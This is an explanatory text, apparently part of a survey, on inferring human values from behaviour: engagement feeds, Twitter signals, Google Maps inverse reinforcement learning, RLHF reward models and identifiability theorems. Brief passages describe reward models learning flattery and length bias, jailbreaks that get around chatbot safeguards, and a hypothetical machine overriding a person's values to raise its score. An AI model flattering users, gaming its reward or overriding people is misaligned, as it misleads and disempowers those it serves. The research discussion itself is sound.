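
Companies that infer preferences from the behaviour of millions of people rarely ask them why they acted as they did. A social media platform counts clicks and replies, a map service records which roads people take, and a developer of language models collects judgements about which of two answers is better. Of the systems described below, only the map service uses inverse reinforcement learning in the full sense. But all of them infer what people value from their choices, so hidden influences can cause the same errors. The systems also affect what people see next, so a wrong inference can change the behaviour that the company records afterwards.

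### Longer sessions and worse-off users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Like Peysakhovich's dieters, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. The user scrolls through a stream of items. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, but viewing the item means giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. System 1 moves the user on to the next item automatically with probability p, even if system 2 has lost interest. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", the quality that makes someone reach for one more potato chip.

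A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1−p) items, each of which costs W and brings system 2 nothing. Adding the phases gives

session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

System 2 foresees all this, so the user stays away if the expected welfare is negative. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

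| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Longest sessions | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Sessions could grow from 5 items to 8 because a platform made its feed more interesting or because it made it more moreish, but users would be better off in the first case and worse off in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the feed's moreishness, sessions are longest when p is at the level where the user gets no benefit. If p rises any further, the user quits. The model can therefore explain why somebody might use a platform heavily and then delete their account.

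More detailed data on session lengths would not solve the problem, because the formulas imply that exchanging p and q leaves the whole distribution unchanged. For example, if v is 4, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 views 6 items per visit and gains 14, while a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 also views 6 items but gains only 2.

Content that is hard to put down may also be better, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p, starting from the original feed. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p reaches about 0.9. Sessions lengthen throughout, from 5 items at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5 and almost 14 when welfare reaches zero. An observer who learned that engagement was a good guide to welfare when p was low would be wrong to rely on it when p is high.

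The model favours platforms by assuming that users know their own weakness, so on average a visit never leaves them worse off than staying away. A naive user, who doesn't expect system 1 to take over, would also visit the most moreish feed in the table, view 14 items and lose 4 units. Kleinberg and colleagues, like Peysakhovich, assume that system 2's preferences define welfare. They also mention experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that platforms put advertising revenue ahead of their users.

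### Estimating value from one button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate value on Twitter. They define a hidden variable V, which is 1 if a user values a tweet and 0 otherwise, and calculate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did with the tweet. To infer V, they assume that a user who presses "See less often" does not value the tweet, and they call this button the anchor. Unlike an anchor in econometrics, which is an action with a known reward, this one is an action with a known meaning. Milli describes the method as assuming that people are rational in one strong signal and using that signal to interpret the rest.

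Suppose users value half of all tweets and press the button on 2% of them. If every press is on an unvalued tweet, they press it on 4% of unvalued tweets. Now suppose they press it on only 1% of the tweets they reply to. Then

P(V=0 | reply) = P(press | reply) / P(press | V=0) = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25

so users value 75% of the tweets they reply to. The calculation assumes that replying is related to pressing the button only through value.

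Clicking violates this assumption, since users often clicked on a tweet before deciding that they wanted fewer like it, probably because they needed to read it first. If they pressed the button on 5% of the tweets they clicked, the formula would put the share of unvalued tweets among those clicked at 125%.

Milli and colleagues therefore drew a graph of how the behaviours depend on each other, and fitted it to three days of data on notifications that recommend tweets. Value affects every behaviour except whether the user views the notifications tab. A user can click on a notification in the tab or open it from the phone's home screen, and can then reply, retweet, watch a video and so on. Viewing the tab, clicking and opening also affect whether the user presses "See less often". The method needs three conditions:

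- Value affects the chance of a press, whatever else the user does.
- Pressing the button doesn't affect any other behaviour in the graph.
- A press is equally strong evidence about value whether or not the user clicked or opened the notification first.

Given the graph and these conditions, the probability of value is identifiable for every combination of behaviours, but only if the observer supplies some further numbers. Milli and colleagues assumed that users value half of all notifications and none of those on which they press the button. They also needed to know how often users click on notifications they value and on those they don't. To estimate this, they compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others.

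For example, if users click on 10% of random notifications and 20% of chosen ones, they must click on 30% of the notifications they value, so they value three quarters of the notifications they click on. If users press the button on 3% of clicked notifications, they press it on 12% of the clicked ones they don't value. If they press it on only 1.2% of the notifications they click on and reply to, a tenth of these are ones they don't value.

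The estimates depended heavily on the choice of graph. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a tweet, given each behaviour. Before any behaviour is observed, the probability is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Behaviours linked only through value | Full graph without arrows from clicking and opening to the button | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
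| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The simplest graph produced mostly negative probabilities, which the researchers replaced with zeros. Without the extra arrows, most behaviours still looked like evidence against value. The full graph gave a more plausible ordering and finer distinctions. For example, spending a long time in the app after a notification was strong evidence of value if the user opened the app because of the notification (0.906), but much weaker evidence if they were already in the app (0.641).

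This is limited evidence that the method measures value. Milli and colleagues revised the graph because its results looked wrong, and judged the final version mainly by whether its results seemed plausible. They suggest comparing the estimates with surveys but don't report such a comparison. The high figure for staying on a tweet is a reason for caution, since people may also linger on a tweet because it makes them angry or they can't stop watching.

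A biased anchor would distort every other estimate. In the simple example, if users press the button on 2% of tweets about a war, the observer concludes that half of these tweets are unvalued. But if half of the presses come from people who find the news upsetting and still, on reflection, want to follow it, only a quarter of the tweets are unvalued.

Temptation could cause the opposite error. Suppose users would, on reflection, rather not see 80% of the celebrity gossip in their feeds, but find it so tempting that they press the button on only 1% of that gossip, instead of 4%. They then press it on 0.8% of all gossip, and the observer concludes that they value 80% of gossip, when they value only 20%. The graph has no variable for temptation, so more data would not correct this. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor for a similar reason. People also use it to bookmark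 a tweet or end a conversation.

### What users said about their feeds

Researchers can also ask users directly. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting engagement, and in April 2023 its algorithm used ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

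The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw the tweets mixed together and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

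| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets. If time spent measured value, this would mean that the algorithm served users better. Participants did slightly prefer the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement is some evidence of what people value. But for political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones to those the algorithm chose.

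Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so collected. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A person who asks for such a feed may value it on reflection or may just be loyal to her side, and we can't tell which from her answers. Someone who enjoys angry tweets might also be ashamed to tell a researcher. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per participant to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could achieve by ranking on stated preferences.

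The algorithm also influenced the comparison feed. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes, so the most recent tweets partly reflect its past rankings. The algorithm's real effect on what people see could therefore be larger than the measured one. On the other hand, Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents over up to three months. Their own participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

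### Routes that the app may have suggested

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 110 million recorded trips to infer which routes travellers prefer. Its reward function has 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust believe that this is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. Every segment has a reward of zero or less, with lower rewards for segments that are worse for the traveller, and the app recommends the route with the highest total reward. The researchers started with predicted travel times and manual penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. They then added a neural network that scores segments by their features, and a separate adjustment for each segment. The per-segment adjustments account for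 nearly all the parameters.

Softmax planning over the whole road network would need too much computation, so the algorithm assumes that travellers choose by softmax for a limited number of steps and then follow the highest-reward route. In tests on nine cities, a limit of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than the standard maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing the next few turns carefully and approximating the rest.

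The global model reproduced 49.6% of drivers' routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that used travel times and manual penalties, a relative improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested in a smaller region, the improvement was about 24%. They call these gains in route quality, but the test measures agreement with the routes people took. If a hidden influence affects both the training trips and the test trips, a model that reproduces the influence scores better.

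The adjustments for individual segments show how easily a reward function compensates for missing information. In Spokane, the map showed a segment as open to cars when flexible posts blocked it, so the model gave the segment a large negative reward, as though drivers disliked it. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes, so the model raised the road's reward. Both adjustments improve the recommendations. But if Spokane removed the posts and opened the segment, the model would keep routing drivers around it until new data corrected the reward.

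Live traffic may be a more serious confounder. For engineering reasons, the researchers used travel times estimated from past traffic. Suppose an accident blocks a bridge and drivers take a longer road to avoid the queue. The accident affects both which route they choose and how long each route takes. A model given only the usual travel times would infer that these drivers like the longer road.

The app's own suggestions are another likely influence. Barnes and colleagues took their data from trips in "active navigation mode". According to the help page they cite for these data, Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, collection for turn-by-turn navigation begins shortly after the user taps Start. Google also explains that the app shows any alternative routes, and that a user who wants one selects it before tapping Start. Drivers in the dataset had therefore normally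 seen a suggested route before setting off.

Barnes and colleagues don't discuss whether these suggestions influenced the recorded routes. They acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences, but they attribute this to noisy and suboptimal trips. They explain that they didn't limit the model to the five or so routes that Google's routing service returns because the driver's actual route is often not among them. This is some evidence that drivers don't simply obey the app.

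An app's suggestions could mislead the model even if only some drivers follow them. Suppose drivers value route B 1 unit more than route A, but the app suggests A. If 60% follow the suggestion without thinking and the rest choose by softmax, 71% take A, and the observer infers that A is better by 0.88. If the app suggests B instead, 89% take B, and the observer infers that B is better by 2.1. In both cases the data appear to confirm the suggestion, so a model trained on them would keep making it.

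The company could fix the problem in this example by recording each suggestion and sometimes choosing it at random. Drivers would take A on 71% of trips when the app suggested A and on 11% when it suggested B. If drivers are equally willing to follow either suggestion, the 60-point difference is the share who follow the app automatically. The company could then estimate the preferences of the others. However, some drivers follow the app because they think it knows about delays they can't see. Their choices show that they want to arrive quickly and trust the app, but reveal little about which road they like.

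### Raters with different aims

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to compare two answers to the same question, fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to these judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually model each judgement as a softmax choice between the two answers, with σ equal to 1 and each answer's score as its value.

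Comparisons avoid several problems with observed behaviour. The developer knows exactly which options the rater saw, and can choose them. The choice doesn't lead the rater into a new state, so the developer doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities or how heavily the rater discounts the future. But raters may be tired, misinformed or eager to please, and may disagree about what makes an answer good.

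*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or a passing error. In one example, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

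Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by the average probability that raters prefer each one to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs that are compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. The best-fitting scores then match each answer's average win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from becoming too large, so an answer with a higher win rate gets a higher score.

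Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to pick a lock. The developer has told 60% of raters to judge answers by helpfulness and 40% to judge them by harmlessness, as in a real dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues study. The developer doesn't record which raters got which instruction. Each rater always chooses the answer that better meets their instruction.

| Answer | Utility for helpfulness raters | Utility for harmlessness raters | Average utility | Average win rate |
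|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 3 | −10 | −2.2 | 60% |
| General explanation | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 70% |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The reward model ranks the general explanation first, as average utility does. But it ranks detailed instructions above refusal, even though refusal has higher average utility. The comparisons record which answer each rater prefers but not how strongly, so the harmlessness raters' strong objection counts no more than a mild preference.

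The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes. If the developer leaves out refusal, detailed instructions beat the general explanation by 60% to 40%. The general explanation wins in the full set only because everybody prefers it to refusal. Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the helpfulness raters falsely claimed to prefer refusal to the general explanation, the explanation's win rate would fall to 40% and detailed instructions would come first with 60%.

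*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. Detailed instructions are the Condorcet winner here, because 60% of raters prefer them to each alternative. Rejecting them gives the better result, so this property of Borda count isn't always a fault. The paper also cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's observation that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. A ranking that depends on the available alternatives may therefore shift during training.

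The comparisons sometimes contain signs of hidden context. In the example, everybody prefers the general explanation to refusal, so the scores of these two answers should be far apart. But detailed instructions beat both by 60% to 40%, which would require the two scores to be equal. No single set of scores can fit both facts. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer. On the dataset that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, their method detected the conflict without information about which aim lay behind each comparison. Penalising answers with widely spread scores then made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful answers that users obtain with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

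A wide spread shows that the data are missing something, but doesn't identify what. The developer could instead record each rater's aim and fit a separate reward for each aim, just as recording the audience separated the diner's visits, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each aim deserves. Asking raters for numerical scores would help in principle, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting such scores by least squares recovers average utility. That works only if a score of 3 means the same thing to every rater.

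### Changing one feature of an answer

Some reward models go wrong even when every rater has the same aim. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, takes a causal perspective on learning from preferences. One causal question is how raters' judgements of an answer would change if only one of its features changed.

Suppose raters care only about correctness and always recognise the correct answer. In 80% of the pairs they see, the correct answer is the longer one. A reward model that can detect length but not correctness would give the longer answer an extra 1.39 units of reward, because raters choose it 80% of the time. Training a language model on this reward would make its answers longer without making them more accurate.

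The developer can pad an answer without changing its content and ask raters to compare the two versions, an experiment that an observer of ordinary behaviour usually can't run. If length has no effect on these raters, they will choose each version half the time, and the developer will know that the 1.39 units came from something else. Enough such comparisons in the training data would also correct the reward model.

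An experiment helps less if the feature really does influence the raters. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they agree with the rater's political opinions, and raters choose the agreeable one 70% of the time. The experiment correctly finds that agreement adds 0.85 units to an answer's score. The raters may want a chatbot that shares their opinions, or they may be enjoying flattery that they would reject if they noticed it. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of the 0.85 to keep.

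## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from other influences

We can know exactly how a chatbot's flattery or a gambler's medicine changes a person's behaviour without knowing what that person values. Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* simplifies the problem to an imaginary agent, H, whose behaviour is fully known.

H has two buttons, B0 and B1, and presses one of them every turn. Someone else controls a third button, X. H starts with B0, and each press of X makes H switch to the other button. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's entire algorithm, and the observer knows it.

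Armstrong gives three reward functions that fit H's behaviour. H may want to press B0, in which case X resembles coercive brain surgery. H may want to press B1, in which case X releases it from annoying social obligations. Or X may switch which button gives H pleasure. Suppose H runs for ten turns and scores 1 for each press it wants.

| What H wants | What X does | Score if nobody presses X | Score if somebody presses X at the start |
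|---|---|---|---|
| B0 presses | Coerces H | 10 | 0 |
| B1 presses | Frees H | 0 | 10 |
| Whichever button is currently pleasant | Changes H's tastes | 10 | 10 |

Somebody who wants to help H should leave X alone in the first case, press it in the second, and do either in the third. Watching H doesn't show which case applies, because all three accounts predict every press correctly. People would probably describe the gambler's drug as the first kind of button, a correction of Omar's beliefs about his neighbours as the second, and a change of appetite as the third, but they would be relying on opinions they already have about drugs, neighbours and appetites.

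### One policy fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner that turns R into a policy. They assume the observer knows the person's entire policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so that a shortage of data plays no part in the problem. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

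For any policy and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner outputs that policy for every reward function. Knowing everything a person would do therefore rules out no reward function, unless the observer also knows something about the planner.

Two other constructions are just as short. Define a reward function from the policy itself:

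R_π(s,a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, turns the reward R_π into the policy π. For any planner p, let −p be the opposite planner, given by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so for every planner and reward that together produce π, the opposite planner and opposite reward produce it too.

Consider a woman who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry.

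| Planner | Reward function | Why she takes the umbrella in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 for suiting the weather | It is the best option |
| Anti-rational | −1 for suiting the weather | It is the worst option, and she always picks the worst |
| Indifferent | Any | She would take it whatever she wanted |

Under softmax choice, the choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of reward to noise, so an anti-rational planner with reward −r and noise level −σ behaves the same as a planner with reward r and noise level σ. Observers exclude the anti-rational planner by assuming that σ is positive. Few would object to this assumption about the planner, but no record of choices supports it.

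Amin and Singh could remove most of the ambiguity about the reward by varying the environment, because they knew that the demonstrator was optimising. Varying the environment does not solve the problem when the planner is also unknown, because a wrong reward combined with a suitable planner can still predict the right action in every environment.

The Bayesian form of the problem shows where an assumption has to enter. The likelihood of a policy, given a reward, is

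P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. The observer cannot calculate it without a prior P(p). If this prior treats p and −p as equally likely, then the evidence leaves the odds between R and −R exactly where they started. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

They also ask how badly a machine could do if it acted on behalf of someone whose reward it didn't know. Regret is the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total the machine achieves. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which. Picking one risks a regret of 2, while tossing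 a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever option is better. No strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the countless theories that fit their data, but an observer who does the same may not conclude that "she wants to stay dry and is fairly sensible". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and find that absurd pairs of values and rationality are among the simplest.

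They argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The absurd pairs consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum complexity.

Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy has a million bits, and each operation, such as applying a planner or wrapping a policy, takes 100 bits. Every compatible pair of planner and reward then takes at least 999,900 bits, and the indifferent planner with a reward of zero takes at most 1,000,100. If a reasonable account of her values and biases takes 10,000 bits more than the policy, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour the indifferent planner over that account by a factor of at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

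Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable account needs many extra bits, and they support this with evidence that human irrationality is hard to define. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to quantify this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of work on rationality have not produced a simple recipe.

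Such disagreement might only show that people make mistakes about a fact that has a simple description. But even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable account would be about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity would still not select it. Whether or not the conjecture is true, simplicity also does little to separate (p, R) from its opposite twin (−p, −R), because the two differ only by two minus signs.

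Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner, which is very simple, and limiting only the reward's complexity still allows a reward of zero. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude those pairs, but it should still allow hybrids that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others. Choosing a programming language in which the reasonable account is very short would work, but the language's designer would already have to know which account was reasonable.

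### Where the missing assumptions come from

People regularly infer each other's aims and often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these from observation alone. The researchers hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer people's aims.

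The theorem is compatible with this hope, because it shows only that the observer needs some assumption, which could be simple and uncontroversial. For example, ruling out anti-rational planners eliminates the umbrella woman's opposite twin with no obvious drawback. But it does not settle whether a smoker values smoking, because a planner that makes cue-triggered mistakes and one that is rationally addicted are both plausible.

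The process that produces the behaviour may provide further evidence. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold beats her hand, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to match his bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he probably has the better hand. Both rewards explain her decision, even though they are exact opposites.

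If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. Two programs that behave identically can differ in this way, so an agent's internal workings contain evidence that its policy does not. The observer would still have to assume that a variable called "card estimate" estimates something about cards. For a human Alice, the observer would have to work out what patterns in her brain represent. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would be easier and probably satisfy most people, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting those games also requires assumptions.

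Another option is to partly trust the planner. The observer can start by assuming that people choose roughly by softmax, then let a flexible model of the planner adapt to the data. Alternatively, the observer can train the model on tasks where the reward is known and apply it where the reward is unknown. Rohin Shah and colleagues pioneered learning biases from data in 2019. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues used demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. The benefit over assuming softmax choice was very limited, and they attributed this to the brittleness of their learned planner, according to *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021).

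Training on known rewards also requires assumptions about what participants want and whether they plan the same way in other settings. Participants paid for each point in a game may want points, but they may also want to finish early or impress the experimenter. Someone who plans well in a game may also plan badly when tempted by cake.

Assumptions about the planner matter even more when the observer can change people as well as watch them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can leave a person alone or override him so that he perfectly pursues a new reward it chooses. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% probability to his original reward remaining the right standard after the override, and 1% to the new reward becoming his. If left alone, he scores 10. The machine finds a new reward so easy to satisfy that he would score 100 on it while still scoring 9.5 on his original reward.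 Overriding him has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, which is higher than 10, so the machine overrides him.

A person who makes mistakes is at risk even without the 1%, because the machine could raise his score by making him pursue his own reward perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not capture self-determination. Somebody who values making his own choices would want the reward to include that, but the machine could not infer it from his behaviour without further assumptions.

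### How wrong a model can be

Nobody will ever have an exact model of the planner. Skalse (2025) observes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

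Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the person's actions under the real policy to their probability under the model, and it is zero if the two agree. They measure the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

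The discouraging result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof uses a demonstrator who strongly favours tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the dataset, but only if the true reward has one particular value. Hong and colleagues regard this as contrived, which seems fair because real biases don't depend on which actions an observer happened to record.

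The encouraging result assumes that each action's log-probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence. Roughly, the assumption means that an action cannot become less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid example in which a near-optimal traveller violates this assumption, because going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

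The diner who dislikes tipping is an example of this confounding. Her own reward for tipping is −1 and an audience adds 3, but the observer's model leaves out the audience. The table shows cases that differ in how often somebody is watching.

| Visits with an audience | Tip rate | Divergence from the model | Inferred reward | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 0.519 | +1.14 | 4.60 |
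| 40% | 51% | 0.134 | +0.05 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.009 | −0.71 | 0.09 |

The squared error is between eight and ten times the divergence in every row, so improving the model reliably improves the inference. But the error can still be large enough that the observer gets the sign of her preference wrong, which happens when an audience is present on about 38% of visits or more.

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of human behaviour affect the inferred reward. They used simulated travellers who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping, and a game in which players land a spacecraft. Larger model errors went with larger reward errors, and small model errors did little harm. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, and these players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved as the researchers moved the assumed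 model from near-optimal play towards the way these people played.

In that game the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers knew it, so they could learn how people play for a given pad position and use this as the improved model. An observer of the diner or the Saudi husbands has no such data, because nobody knows their true rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. This work continues *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which they looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for an error in the model to be tolerable. The paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states most of its results using two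 standards. The stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only that both rewards have the same best policies.

A wrong noise level meets both standards. If the observer assumes that σ is 2 when it is really 1, every inferred reward is twice as large as it should be, but the ranking of policies doesn't change. A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a woman's monthly γ is 0.98. She would then value a garden worth 1 unit a month forever as much as a car worth 50 units, since 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. An observer who knows what the car is worth to her but assumes a γ of 0.99 will infer that the garden is worth only 0.5 units a month to her, half its true value.

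Rare actions are another source of large errors. Suppose a driver prefers staying on the road so strongly that softmax choice would take her off it once in a million decisions, but her hand slips and takes her off it once in a thousand. The slips change her behaviour by only a tenth of a percentage point, but they reduce the inferred advantage of staying on the road from 13.8 units to 6.9. This is compatible with the encouraging theorem, because the curvature for a softmax choice between two actions is the product of their probabilities. Here c can therefore be no more than about one in a million, and the theorem allows an error of up to two million times the divergence.

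The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. A slightly wrong model does little harm when people choose each option fairly often and the error doesn't change over time, but it can badly distort estimates of how much people value things they almost never do or whose benefits come far in the future. Many of people's most important values probably concern such things.

### When mistakes are informative

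Chan and colleagues find that an irrational demonstrator can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one if the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator is irrational.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether someone prefers salad to cake by 1 unit or by 2. A perfect optimiser chooses salad every time in both cases, so the observer can't distinguish them, however many lunches they watch. Someone who chooses by softmax with σ equal to 1 picks salad 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the observer can distinguish them by watching enough lunches. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while softmax behaviour identifies it completely.

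Systematic errors can help in the same way. Alice's turn into the doughnut shop narrowed the estimate of the cafe's later reward to a fairly small range, whereas a patient walker who went straight to the cafe would have shown only that she preferred it.

Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible reward functions. An observer tried to infer the reward from the driver's behaviour, and the researchers measured its log loss, the average of −log of the probability it gave to the true reward. Guessing among the four gives a loss of log 4, or 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four rewards, and the loss was 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when he cared enough about speed, and the loss fell to 0.690. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds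 of irrationality they tried gave a lower loss than perfect rationality at some setting. These were the best settings out of many, so the result doesn't show that typical human biases help the observer.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased demonstrators as softmax choosers, the observer often did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. In the diner example, too, ten visits raised the log loss from 0.69 to 6 for the observer who began by thinking rewards of +1 and −1 equally likely.

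But the model did not always have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another also did better. With Peysakhovich's dieters, however, a small error about how they anticipated temptation brought back the standard method's mistake.

All these demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not score inferences about real people, because measuring a person's true reward would itself require assumptions about that person's biases.

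### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli gives a small example in which choosing the model that predicts behaviour best makes the inference about reward worse. That choice is tempting because researchers can't check an inferred reward against a person's values.

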